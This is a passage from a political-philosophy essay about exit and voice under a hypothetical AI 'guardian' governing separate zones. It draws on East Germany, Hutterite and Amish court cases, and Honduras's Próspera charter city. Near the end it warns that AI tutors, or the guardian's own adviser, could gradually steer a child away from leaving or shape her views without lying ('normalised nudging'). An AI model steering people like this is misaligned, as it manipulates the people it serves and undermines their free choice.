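If organising reduces a citizen's payoff by 0.2, those with the poor alternative will still organise and end up with 0.3. Those with the good alternative won't organise and will get 0.6, twice as much. Their good alternative would strengthen their bargaining position if they did organise, but it also gives them less reason to do so. An observer who judged a zone by its petitions and protests would therefore think that freedom to leave had made these people weaker.

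People's voice also depends on how much rulers lose when people leave. Rulers who lose little have little reason to bargain, and people who expect this don't organise. Gehlbach mentions Russian workers in the 1990s, who often went months without wages and did not strike. The unpaid wages were concentrated in firms that dominated their local labour markets and so had little fear of losing workers. A guardian that needed nothing from people might keep 0.95 out of 1 if they all left the framework. If they had nowhere to go and their alternative was worth nothing, organising would get them 0.025, which would hardly justify the effort.

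Gehlbach also considers what rulers would do if they could make leaving or organising harder. They always gain from making it harder to organise. They may not gain from making it harder to leave, because although they can then offer people less, people also have more reason to organise. The guardian's three common rules forbid Abbey to stop people leaving but allow it to ban petitions, meetings and newspapers. Abbey's council would have good reason to impose those bans, since some of its opponents would leave and the bans would make it harder for the rest to organise.

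Loyal people can do badly in this model. The council can offer the brewer's mother less if her loyalty means that she could never bear to leave Abbey, but she may do better if it means that she feels a duty to speak up for Abbey's good, because organising is then easier for her. Gehlbach raises the possibility that rulers could treat people who would leave differently from people who wouldn't, as an airline charges business travellers more. The few people close to leaving protect everyone else, as Buchanan expected, only if a government has to treat everyone alike. With a good enough model of each resident, Harbour's company could give a discount to every tenant who was about to leave and raise the rent for all the others.

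### East Germany in 1989

For most of its history, East Germany seemed to support Hirschman's view that exit weakens voice. Soviet forces put down an uprising in 1953, and the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop people leaving. As Gehlbach notes, at least 10,000 people a year still got to West Germany, where they became citizens automatically and already spoke the language. The government encouraged some of its loudest critics to go. Opposition remained quiet, while protests occasionally broke out in neighbouring communist countries.

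Clark and colleagues give the opposite explanation for the quiet, that protest became pointless because the Wall took away people's only credible threat, which was to leave. This fits the years after 1961 but not the comparison with neighbouring countries. Poles had no other Polish state to take them in, so if people need a way out before they will protest, Poland should have been quieter than East Germany. Gehlbach notes that Polish dissidents had the support of the Catholic Church, while East Germans had no comparable institution.

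Letting people go did not give the government lasting peace either. In late 1983 it relaxed its emigration rules under international pressure, and about 65,200 additional people left. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) compares crime in counties that lost many people with counties that lost few. At first, crime of all kinds fell where more people had left, as one would expect if the troublemakers had gone. Several years later, political crimes, mostly attempts to cross the border, rose sharply in the same places. People had learned from their neighbours that defying the government was a good way to get an exit visa. An internal government report found that each permitted departure usually led to one or two new applications to leave.

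The first wave of emigration led to more attempts to emigrate, but it probably reduced demands for reform. According to the abstract of another version of the paper, the wave reduced participation in the 1989 revolution, though the growing wish to leave partly offset this. This result is less certain because the published article measures crime instead of protest.

In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. That autumn crowds marched through Leipzig on thirteen Mondays in a row, with more than 300,000 people on 6 November. The Wall opened three days later. Hirschman had described exit (leaving) and voice (protest) mainly as alternatives, so he had to explain why both were growing at the same time.

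One explanation is that when the government failed to stop the exodus, East Germans got a clearer idea of how many others were unhappy and whether the government would still use force. People had kept their opinions private, so nobody had known how widespread the unhappiness was. Protesting was also becoming less risky because Moscow had let Poland and Hungary go their own way earlier that year. The departures also provoked people who wanted to stay. Some marchers shouted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Hirschman asked activists in Leipzig what the second slogan had meant. To some it meant that they were staying although they didn't like it, and to others it was a warning that the government would not get rid of them.

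Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003), whose results Gehlbach reports, compared emigration and protest across East German counties and municipalities. Places with more emigration had more protest up to a point, beyond which more emigration went with less protest. A few departures seem to have encouraged the people who remained to protest, while larger numbers seem to have taken away people who would have marched.

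This is the best historical evidence that exit can strengthen voice, but it involves people leaving the country altogether. An East German who moved from Leipzig to Dresden put no pressure on the government. One member of its ruling Politburo called the loss of people to West Germany tormenting, because the state could not run its economy without them. A guardian could run everything without the people who left, and if it governed the whole Earth, they would have no other country to go to.

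### Who would protest together?

By Schoppa's reasoning, the common rules should provoke strong protest because people can't escape them, just as they can't escape the price of water. But he also expects protest to depend on ties between people who have lived near each other for years. In a framework where moving is nearly free, people may not stay anywhere long enough to form those ties. They would then share a reason to organise against the guardian but have few of the friendships that make organising possible.

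Sorting into communities could also divide people's complaints. Suppose Orchard, Abbey and Harbour have 100 residents each and share three rules, each unpopular in a different community.

| Common rule | Objectors in Orchard | In Abbey | In Harbour | Total out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on medical software | 90 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| Shared school curriculum | 10 | 80 | 20 | 110 |
| Ban on rival superintelligences | 10 | 10 | 70 | 90 |

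Each rule has a large majority against it in one zone, but none has a majority against it overall. To form one, the objectors would have to trade support, with Orchard backing Abbey on the curriculum and Abbey backing Orchard on software. Political parties make deals like this all the time, but their members usually meet. Abbey's parents may never have met anyone from Orchard, and may have moved to Abbey partly to get away from people like those in Orchard.

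Sorting also makes collective complaint easier in some ways. Ninety of Orchard's hundred residents agree about the software, so their assembly can speak for them without anyone having to start a movement. Three zone governments can also negotiate more easily than 300 strangers. But a zone government will pass on only the complaints it shares. Abbey's council would gladly object to the curriculum, but it has no reason to speak for the ten Abbey residents who need the banned software. Those ten could move to Orchard, where the assembly would take up their case, but the software would be banned there too.

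## What must be in place before someone is free to leave?

When the brewer left Abbey, she had a trade, some savings and a good idea of what Harbour was like. Her sixteen-year-old niece still lives in Abbey, where the council decides what she learns at school and her parents have chosen a husband for her. Under the third common rule, the niece has the same right to leave as her aunt had. That right is *formal*, which means that nobody may stop her from leaving, but she may not have a *real* ability to leave.

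### What the niece would need

She would have to know that other zones exist, have a fair idea of how people live in them, and be able to imagine herself as one of those people. She would also need something to live on, a zone willing to admit her, and the ability to bear losing the people who stayed behind. If any of these is missing, she may spend her whole life in Abbey even though nobody prevents her from leaving.

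*Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) describes young men who left the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints (FLDS), an American polygamous sect, with very little. Some left by choice. The leader, Warren Jeffs, sent others away because men can have several wives each only if there are fewer men than women. Many of these "lost boys" ended up unemployed or abusing drugs. Ben-Porath adds that seeing this may have made boys still in the sect less willing to leave.

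Money and a welcome would have helped the lost boys, but they do less for people who can't separate themselves from their community. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain its members. It can forbid something, threaten a penalty such as banishment, or shape people so deeply that they would have to become someone else to act differently. Fagan thinks a right to leave offers some remedy for prohibitions and penalties but very little for the effects of upbringing.

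Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law lets them divorce like anyone else. But Fagan says they grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally. He also says that their standing as adults depends on marriage and that their parents would face disgrace if they came home. He quotes another Hindu woman who said, "My culture is like blood coursing through every vein in my body." He concedes that someone who can say this can reflect on her upbringing, and that some women do leave. But he argues that leaving is far harder for some people than for others, so an equal right to leave does not give them an equal chance of doing so.

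Even a very generous guardian could not spare people every loss when they leave. Ben-Porath cites Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture. A guardian can try to remove the penalties that Abbey adds, but the brewer will still miss the hymns and her mother's company because they were worth having.

### Kukathas and Okin

Kukathas, whose liberal archipelago leaves groups almost entirely to themselves, holds that the formal right to leave is enough. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that for Kukathas freedom of association is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs whether or not they chose them. In a passage that Fagan quotes, Kukathas calls leaving "the individual's only fundamental right", and in another he writes that people's preferences "have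 no bearing" on whether they are free. On this view, if the niece wants to stay because of how her parents raised her, she is still free, since nobody would stop her from leaving.

Two arguments support this view. First, suppose Harbour's company offered the brewer a million dollars a year to stay. She would then give up much more by leaving, but it would be odd to say that the offer had made her less free. Second, upbringing shapes everyone's wants. Children in Orchard learn to like elections much as children in Abbey learn to like hymns. If upbringing could make someone unfree, some authority would have to decide whose wants were authentic, and Kukathas does not trust any authority with that power.

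Even so, his view requires more than permission to leave, because people who leave a group need somewhere to go. *Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas, 2013) relates the right of exit to the kind of group a person is leaving, the society she wants to enter and her own status. In existing liberal countries, the wider society takes her in, but the framework has no wider society, only other zones and whatever the guardian provides.

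The political philosopher Susan Okin made the case for a realistic right of exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than their brothers, marry earlier and with less choice, and learn from childhood that their purpose is to serve a family. These customs give girls more reason to leave than their brothers, whom the group treats better, but also make them less prepared to go. A formal right to leave therefore helps girls less than it helps their brothers, even though girls need it more.

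Okin also objected to the choice such a girl faces. The niece may love her religion and her parents and want only to avoid marrying a man she did not choose. If her only protection is leaving, she must accept the marriage or give up everything else. She would be better off if she could refuse the husband and stay, but the three common rules don't help her do that.

Kukathas may be right about the meaning of freedom, but if the right to leave is supposed to make governments behave better, Okin's point matters more. Abbey's council has no reason to treat girls better if hardly any of them can imagine leaving. Buchanan expected that the few people close to leaving would protect everyone else. If those few are all men with a trade, the council can keep them by improving the workshops without changing the marriage customs.

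### Leaving with nothing

The Supreme Court of Canada considered what a community owes its former members in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). Hutterites are Christians who farm in colonies and own everything in common. When several members of the Interlake Colony, a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, joined the Radio Church of God, the colony expelled them, and they sued for a share of the property they had helped to build up. Esau's *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* explains that the Court upheld the expulsions and ruled that former members had no claim to a share. Justice Ritchie wrote for the majority that the colony was "merely an arm of the church" and not a business whose members could expect profits. Justice Pigeon, dissenting, thought that freedom of religion included the freedom to change religion, and that the colony's rules made this nearly impossible for people who had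 grown up there.

The rules appear in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a tax case about similar colonies in Alberta. Members promised to work without pay and to hand over everything they owned or later inherited. Those who left or were expelled could take nothing with them. The tax authorities had assessed each member on an equal share of the farm's profits. The court held that members had no right to any profits, so their only taxable income was the value of the food, clothing, housing and care they received. A Hutterite could therefore leave after forty years of work with no savings. Esau writes that, unless the colony makes a gift, leavers have only the skills they happen to have learned.

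A fair procedure did not help much either. In 1992 Canada's Supreme Court cancelled the expulsion of some members of the Lakeside Colony because they had not received proper notice. The colony gave them notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion and awarded the members nothing, although they had lived in the colony all their lives.

The colonies have a case for not letting leavers take a share of the property. Suppose 100 people own land worth $20 million. If every leaver could take an equal share, ten departures would cost the colony $2 million, and it might have to sell fields that the other ninety depend on. A member who suspected that others were about to leave would also have a reason to leave first.

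A rich guardian could avoid this problem by paying the $200,000 itself. But if it paid only people who left, it would be bribing them to go. If it paid everyone, the colony's rules would require members to hand the money over. The guardian could overrule those rules, or it could keep each member's money until she left, which would again reward leaving. Each of these policies would change life inside the colony, even for members who never thought of leaving.

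### Two more years of school

*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972, was about what children learn before they are old enough to leave their community. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, but three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, took their children out after eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. They believed high school would draw the children away from God and Amish life. A local court fined each father $5.

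The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* notes that this exempted the young people of an entire religion from a general law. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the Amish trained their teenagers well for farm life and that another year or two of school would add little. He also found no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on anyone.

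Justice White agreed with the result but was more concerned about those who left. He pointed out that many Amish children left when they reached adulthood and had to make their way in the world like everyone else (Morgan 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*). Justice Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children should have a say. He accepted the exemption for Yoder's daughter Frieda, who had testified that she shared her father's beliefs, but the other two children had not testified. Children, he wrote, have "constitutionally protectible interests" (Foster 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*). Justice Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children disagreed with their parents.

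Stewart's reply does not address Okin's concern, which is how a girl comes to agree with her parents. Asking the girl, as Douglas wanted, would not fully address it either. A fifteen-year-old who has known only one way of life will probably say she wants to continue it, and she may be right, but she has little to compare it with. White's observation is the best evidence that eight years of school were enough for some people to leave, but it doesn't show how many others would have left after ten.

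If machines did nearly all the work, the dispute about job skills would matter much less. A girl who left an Amish farm would need neither algebra nor carpentry to earn a living. Her knowledge of other ways of life would matter more, and that was the part of high school the Amish parents objected to most.

### What a guarantee would require

Ben-Porath thinks liberal states face a dilemma. If they only declare that everyone may leave, that right is empty for people who have no money and nowhere to go. If they try to make leaving realistic, they have to change how communities educate children and pass on property, and may destroy what the other members value. Texas intervened drastically in 2008, when officials removed 439 children and young women from an FLDS ranch after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage. Some of the women did not want to go. Within two months the Texas Supreme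 Court held that the state had not justified removing all the children, and most of them went home.

A guardian that set out to give the niece a real ability to leave would have a long list of tasks.

| What she needs | What the guardian would do | What it would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of other zones | Send teachers or AI tutors into every school | What counts as a fair description of each zone |
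| The ability to imagine living elsewhere | Inspect lessons, and perhaps life at home | When religious teaching becomes indoctrination |
| Something to live on | Pay her, or make Abbey pay her | How much, and at what age |
| Somewhere to go | Make other zones admit her, or run one itself | How many newcomers a zone can absorb |
| Ties she can bear to cut | Protect visits and letters, and limit shunning | Which family pressure amounts to coercion |

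These tasks would add to the decisions the guardian makes for everyone, though not to its physical power, since it could already overpower any zone. Some tasks involve little discretion, such as paying every leaver the same amount under a rule that anyone can check. But deciding when a catechism becomes indoctrination involves a great deal, and parents in Abbey who thought the guardian had decided wrongly could not escape by moving to Orchard, because the same standard would apply there. The Amish fathers challenged their $5 fines in court and won. Abbey's parents, like the brewer with her heart software, would have no judge to appeal to unless the designers had provided one.

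So the better the guardian protects people's freedom to leave their zones, the more power it needs, and they cannot leave the guardian's own rule. Alexander's UniGov already held some of this power through its compulsory class and child-rearing laws. A guardian that did only what Kukathas would allow could leave Abbey's schools alone, but then many people's freedom to move would be mainly formal.

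To reduce the conflict, Ben-Porath proposes that the wider society protect a minimal right to leave and also build *entrance paths*. These help people who have left to find work, friends and a place in civic life, much as some countries help documented immigrants. She would offer them to adults and put less effort into making children autonomous. In the framework, Orchard could provide housing and mentors for people from Abbey without anyone inspecting Abbey's schools. The lost boys could have used this kind of help. It would do little for the niece if she never comes to want to leave, and by adulthood she may be married with children.

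Intervention can also make communities more closed. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, Bhikhu Parekh warns that communities under outside pressure tend to panic and close ranks. He thinks outsiders also misread what they see. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear headscarves to school, partly to reassure conservative parents, but many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination. An inspector with superhuman intelligence should make fewer such mistakes, but Abbey's parents might resent it just as much and teach their children to distrust everything it told them.

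### Borders that protect and trap

Some things that make a community hard to leave were never meant as punishment. ABlawg (2009) reports that observers attribute the Hutterites' survival over almost five centuries to the boundaries around their communities, which include distinctive dress, their own language, religious education and colonies isolated on huge tracts of land. A child who grows up within these boundaries can keep a way of life that might otherwise disappear, but may find it hard to get a job or make friends in the nearest city.

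As Fagan explains, the philosopher Will Kymlicka accepts restrictions on outsiders, such as rules that stop them buying indigenous land, but rejects restrictions that stop insiders from questioning or leaving their traditions. Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, doubts that the line is so clear. Holding land in common protects a group by stopping outsiders from buying it up, but it also makes it harder for members to leave, because they can't sell their part to fund the move.

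A community afraid that a stronger culture will absorb it can close its borders and filter what its members read and hear. But these defences also trap its members, suppress dissent and cut people off from ideas that might improve their morals. If the community removes the defences, the stronger culture may spread until no other culture is left. Aaron Aggarwal calls this the *symmetry problem* in his subsection of Ramsahoye's article on meta-utopia.

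Aggarwal suggests that competition could force communities to adopt closed borders, so these could become common without anyone imposing them. Suppose two religious communities start with 100 members each and have just enough children to replace each generation. The closed one keeps 95 percent of its children and the open one keeps 60 percent. If nobody joins either community, the closed one will have about 86 members after three generations and the open one about 22. Most of the remaining believers would then live in the closed community, even if the founders of both had valued openness equally.

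Aggarwal thinks any solution would depend on whether defences can be selective. Abbey might block targeted advertising for whisky but allow letters from relatives in Harbour and instructions for getting to Orchard. As Aggarwal says, it is an open question whether technology can do this reliably. Deciding what to block is also politically difficult, because a letter from the brewer describing how much happier she is in Harbour is information about an alternative, but the council considers it propaganda for drink. If the council decides whether the letter gets through, it can keep the niece ignorant, but if the guardian decides, it has taken over part of Abbey's defences.

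Arrivals create the same problem. The three common rules let anyone leave a zone but don't require any zone to admit them. Suppose Orchard has 100 voters, and 120 people arrive from Harbour because they like the parks. If the newcomers then outvote the original residents and cut taxes, those residents lose the community they built. Orchard therefore needs some power to refuse newcomers, but if every zone refuses the niece, she can't use her right to leave Abbey.

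UniGov ran a capital city that admitted anyone, including people no community wanted. A similar city run by the guardian would be a refuge, but its residents would live directly under an authority they could not leave, with no local government in between. They could petition to found a new zone, as Alexander's islanders could, if enough other people wanted to join them.

### What abundance would not fix

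A rich world run by machines would make several of these problems much smaller. The guardian could fly the niece to Orchard, give her a house and support her for life at almost no cost to anyone. In such a world, the lost boys would not have gone hungry, and the expelled Hutterites would not have needed a share of the farm. New land could provide more zones, so a newcomer would be harmed less if any one of them refused her. But a new zone is of little use to a girl who wants to join people she already likes.

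How much money helps depends on whether the same people lack every condition. Suppose 80 of every 100 residents meet each of the niece's five conditions. If the gaps are spread at random, only about 33 people meet all five, and giving everyone money raises that to 41. If the same 20 people lack all five, 80 can already leave, and giving everyone money lets nobody else leave. Okin's account of girls who get less schooling, marry young and have no income of their own suggests that the same people often lack several conditions. Money would then be most useful to people who were already nearly able to leave.

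It also would not make up for losing a family. The niece might have a beautiful house in Orchard while her parents refuse to open her letters. A guardian could protect her right to write to them and perhaps require Abbey to allow visits, but it could not make her father glad to see her.

The most difficult obstacle may come from the same technology. Abbey's council could give every child an AI tutor that knew her better than her parents did. The tutor could discourage the niece from leaving without lying to her. When she mentioned Orchard, it could bring up the friend she would miss most, or choose her favourite story about Abbey's founders that evening. Ramsahoye describes a similar danger as "normalised nudging", in which an AI steers people's thoughts and values so gradually that they experience the result as voluntary. On Kukathas's view the niece would still be free, since nobody would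 stop her if she wanted to leave.

The tutor could watch one girl for ten years and learn what made her want to stay. Preachers also try to make people want to stay, and few liberals would ban sermons, but a preacher addresses a whole congregation and mostly guesses at what will move them. To protect real freedom to leave, the guardian would have to examine every such tutor, which means reading the most intimate conversations in every zone, or offer each child time with an independent adviser. The guardian would have to supply that adviser, which could also nudge the niece, including on the common rules. She might notice the bias in Abbey's tutor by comparing it with Orchard's, but she would have nothing to compare the guardian's adviser with, because it would be the same in every zone.

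## What happened when people tried to found new jurisdictions?

Nobody has lived under a guardian, but people have tried to found places much like the zones, with their own laws and as little interference as possible from existing governments. Many of the founders had lost patience with elections and hoped to attract residents by offering better rules. A charter city or special zone is still under a higher power, the *host state*, whose law permits it to exist. The founders' experience therefore tests whether people who rely on exit can do without voice at the level above.

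### Cities with charters and cities that float

The economist Paul Romer proposed *charter cities* in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land and adopt a charter of rules for it, and only people who chose to move there would live under the charter. Romer saw that investors might not trust the charter, because the host country's next government could break it, so he wanted a richer country to act as *guarantor* and enforce it. He admired Hong Kong, whose residents could not vote out their British governor, although British voters could vote out the government that had appointed him. In a city on that model, the voters with some say over how it is governed live elsewhere.

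Patri Friedman, a software engineer and grandson of Milton Friedman, hoped to found new jurisdictions without a host country. In a 2012 article, he and the political economist Brad Taylor compared government to an industry that is hard for new firms to enter. Existing states claim almost all the land, so a newcomer has to win an election, a revolution or a war before trying anything new, and dissatisfied customers find it hard to switch. *Seasteading*, which means building permanent settlements at sea, would make both entering and switching easier. Smith and Burrows quote a later book, by Joe Quirk with Friedman, in which people live in floating modules that they can detach and sail to another city. A family that disliked Orchard's taxes could then take its house with it when it left.

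Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over the water within 12 nautical miles of its shore, and only that state may authorise artificial islands within 200 nautical miles. Ships on the high seas normally come under the law of the country whose flag they fly, and a warship may board a ship that flies no flag. Seasteaders would therefore still need a country's flag even if they settled far from every coast.

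### Honduras passes a law, loses it and passes another

Honduras was the first country to seriously try charter cities. According to Good Authority's *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (2025), the president's chief of staff, Octavio Sánchez, invited Romer to advise the government in 2011, and Congress passed a law that year allowing "special development regions". Romer expected to lead a commission of outsiders that would do part of a guarantor's work by overseeing the regions. In September 2012 he learned that officials had signed an agreement with private investors without telling the commission, and he left the project. He could not make the government listen, and it went ahead without him.

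Hondurans who opposed the law had more success. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, reports that they collected signatures across the country and filed more than 50 constitutional challenges. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the law down because it put territory outside the government's control. Congress, under its president Juan Orlando Hernández, responded in December by dismissing four of the judges who had voted against the law. A month later it amended the constitution again, and in 2013 it passed a new law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. The Supreme Court, now without those four judges, upheld the new arrangement in 2014.

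A ZEDE could have its own laws, police, taxes and courts. The executive appointed the members of a committee called CAMP, which approved and supervised each zone. The law promised that if it were repealed, people and investors already in a zone would keep their rights for at least ten years. That gave investors some reassurance, but the promise was only as secure as the law itself, which Congress had been able to pass by removing the judges who stood in its way.

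### Próspera and its council

The first ZEDE, Próspera, is on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The fullest account of its history is Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025). The company wrote it for a lawsuit against Honduras, so it is one-sided, but it is useful for understanding how the founders dealt with the state. Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur, started the company in 2017. That December it bought 4.7 acres, and two weeks later CAMP approved the zone. By July 2025 the zone covered 1,027 acres, including land near the mainland port of La Ceiba, and the company had raised more than $166 million. It planned to profit by developing land and by charging residents for government, a business it calls "governance as a service".

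Few people live in Próspera. *Honduras Próspera*, a page on founder Erick Brimen's website, lists 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 of them were physical residents. The other 2,144 were "e-residents", who can do things like register a business without moving to Honduras. Próspera is so far a very small test of whether people will move to a place for its laws.

Residents have some voice in the zone's nine-seat council. According to Frazee's *Próspera Key Terms*, residents choose four members, the company chooses four, and the last seat belongs to the Technical Secretary, the zone's chief executive. Brimen's page says that residents will eventually elect five. New rules need a two-thirds majority, or six votes. The company's four members therefore cannot pass a rule by themselves, but they can block any rule by voting together, even if residents elect the other five.

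Landowners also get an extra vote for each square metre they own, according to Good Authority. The company's first 4.7 acres are about 19,000 square metres, which gives it roughly 75 votes for every person now living in Próspera. Brimen defends the company's seats as a way to protect long-term decisions from short-term politics, and an investor would hesitate to build a town whose first hundred residents could vote to take it. Residents' powers are supposed to increase with the population. At 1,000 residents they may nominate the Technical Secretary, and at 10,000 they may repeal any rule by direct vote. If only physical residents count, Próspera has about a quarter of the 1,000 it needs.

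The other working zone, Ciudad Morazán, is more like Harbour. An Italian businessman, Massimo Mazzone, designed it for Honduran factory workers, and a single owner rents out all the homes and business premises. Good Authority reports that it has no elected body and that leases last three months, with the understanding that troublemakers will not have theirs renewed. Such short leases make it easy for tenants to leave, but also for the owner to remove them, which must discourage complaints. The plan was for 9,000 residents, but in 2023 there were 200.

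Próspera's founders were selling an escape from Honduran politics, but to get it they needed access to Honduran politicians that few Hondurans have. The company's memorial describes months of meetings with CAMP and letters of support from two mayors, a congressman and a governor. In April 2019 company representatives met the president of Honduras and then the justices of the Supreme Court, to whom they gave a list of foreign judges who might sit in a special court for the zones.

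### The host state changes its mind

Xiomara Castro won the presidential election of November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. The Intercept (2024) describes the result as a public backlash against the government that had created them. The company cites a poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. Both can be true, since voters may dislike a policy without it being a main reason for their vote. Dislike of the zones had spread well beyond Castro's party by April 2022, when Congress unanimously repealed the ZEDE law. By Brimen's count, 102 of the 128 members of Congress had voted for the law in 2013.

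Congress also approved an amendment to remove the zones from the constitution, but never ratified it. In September 2024 the Supreme Court struck the zones down instead, ruling that they had been unconstitutional from the start. This went further than a repeal, because rights under a law that was never valid could hardly last another ten years. The company says that Castro's allies had stacked the court. Opponents of the zones could make much the same complaint about the court that approved them in 2014.

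Próspera had offered people a way out of much of Honduran law, but its own land and buildings could not leave Honduras. It had already filed a claim against the country in December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that handles foreign investors' claims against states. It based the claim on a trade agreement between the United States and several countries in the region, and on a contract in which Honduras had promised it stable laws. It asked for nearly $10.8 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual output. The US State Department also warned that Castro's policies could discourage foreign investment, which many people took as support for the company, according to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*.

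Reuters (2024) reported in March that Honduras had begun to withdraw from ICSID. Leaving protected it against some future claims, but the arbitrators kept the case that Próspera had already brought. Honduras, like the company, could not end its dispute with a power above it by leaving.

The claim has since become much smaller. In October 2025 the company asked the arbitrators either to restore its rights or to award it $1.63 billion. That figure is the $1.69 billion the company estimates its business would have been worth if Honduras had kept its promises, minus the $64 million it thinks the business is worth now. The reduced claim is still nearly ten times the money the company raised, and about 5 percent of Honduras's annual economic output. *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (Mealey's, 2026) confirms the new amount.

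The dispute continued through 2026 under Nasry Asfura, a president from the party that had created the zones. He signed the ICSID convention again in March, despite objections from Indigenous and human rights groups described in IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) dates the country's formal return to August. Honduras had asked the arbitrators to rule first on whether they could hear the case. They refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March, partly because they could not decide whether Próspera had been set up lawfully without examining the main facts.

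The zones remained legally void under the new government as of September, according to Cruz (2026) in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. That month the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint against two people connected with Próspera for treason and usurping public office, after the zone swore in one of them as its "civil prosecutor". Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, also reports that the arbitrators planned to inspect the sites in October.

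Próspera answered the complaint by proposing talks with the state and other Honduran institutions, as El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports. The country's anti-corruption council had asked for talks a few days earlier. By late October, Tercera Información was reporting a new campaign to bring the zones back and protests against it.

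Próspera is still open, four years after the repeal and two years after the ruling. The company's claim against Honduras may be one reason, since closing the zone by force would strengthen its case. But the company can sue only because another government negotiated a treaty that lets American investors do so. The zone's residents are less well protected. Próspera promises physical residents that it will not apply harmful new laws to them, but it cannot make that promise for Honduras. In a notice on its *e-Gov Portal*, Próspera disclaims all responsibility for the repeal and the ruling, and says that they may excuse people from obligations that depended on the zone's legal stability.

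### Three attempts at sea

The Seasteading Institute, which Friedman co-founded with money from the investor Peter Thiel, wanted to avoid host states. Building on the open ocean proved too expensive, so it looked for a country with calm, shallow water. In January 2017 it signed a memorandum with the government of French Polynesia to study a floating settlement in a lagoon, with its own special laws. A new company, Blue Frontiers, planned about a dozen buildings at a cost of around $60 million. Many islanders objected to giving up part of a lagoon to rich foreigners. The founders had built nothing by early 2018, when the government, with an election approaching, said that the agreement had expired.

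A year later, an American bitcoin investor, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small floating home off Phuket. A company called Ocean Builders had put it just over 12 nautical miles from the coast, and the couple believed they were in international waters. The Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, which can carry a sentence of life imprisonment or death. The couple fled before the navy arrived in April 2019 and towed the home ashore, about two months after people had moved in. This was the purest test of all the projects described here because it involved the fewest requests to the nearest government.

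Ocean Builders' founders then chose a site where the government was friendly. In October 2020 they bought a cruise ship, reportedly for $9.5 million, and named it *Satoshi*. They planned to anchor it off Panama and sell its 777 cabins to people who wanted to live and work at sea. Panama would accept it only as a ship, so the owners had to follow shipping rules on crew, safety and waste. They could not get insurance, and within about two months they gave up and sold it. Ocean Builders has since built floating homes in a Panamanian marina, under Panamanian law.

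Smith and Burrows judge the seasteading vision "almost entirely impracticable". Cost was a major reason, so cheaper construction might change that, and a guardian's engineers could presumably build a comfortable city in mid-ocean. But the Thai navy's reason for towing the couple's home away had nothing to do with how well it was built, and better engineering would not have given them a right to stay.

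### A zone that its rulers wanted

A company presentation called Próspera's two sites the Hong Kong and Shenzhen of the Caribbean. Shenzhen, the most famous success among special zones, was a border town of about 30,000 people when China made it and some surrounding land a special economic zone in 1980. The city that grew from it had about 17.6 million people in the 2020 census.

Officials of the ruling party founded the Shenzhen special economic zone. Leaders of Guangdong province asked Beijing in 1979 for more freedom to deal with foreign businesses, and Deng Xiaoping supported them. Millions of workers later moved to the zone for better wages, so exit mattered a great deal to its growth, but they could come only because the government let them. For years a fence separated the zone from the rest of China, and Chinese citizens needed a permit to enter. When conservatives in the party attacked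 market reforms after 1989, the zone again needed support from national leaders, and Deng toured the south in 1992 to defend it.

Shenzhen is also the best example here of a zone helping to change a national rule. In December 1987 the city auctioned the right to use a piece of land, although China's constitution still prohibited such transfers. The national legislature amended the constitution the following April to allow them. Shenzhen succeeded because leaders in Beijing wanted growth and had created the zones partly to find out what would produce it. They could have punished the city instead, and it had no power to stop them.

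Official support doesn't guarantee success, and Shenzhen also had the advantage of being next to Hong Kong. But Honduras itself offers a useful comparison too. When Romer arrived, the country already had nearly 70 export processing zones, the oldest dating from 1976. They offered firms tax and customs advantages but remained under Honduran law. The 2022 repeal was not aimed at them, and they have been much safer from the state than the zones set up with more autonomy.

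Many advocates of charter cities now accept that they need the host country's cooperation. The Charter Cities Institute's *Model Charter Reference Guide* (2022) says that most countries would have to pass legislation, and perhaps amend their constitutions, to give a city enough independence. It says the developer and the host country would probably choose most city councils by negotiation. The host would then have a say in the city's government from the start, but future residents could not take part in the negotiation because they would not have arrived yet.

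### Freedom cities and network states

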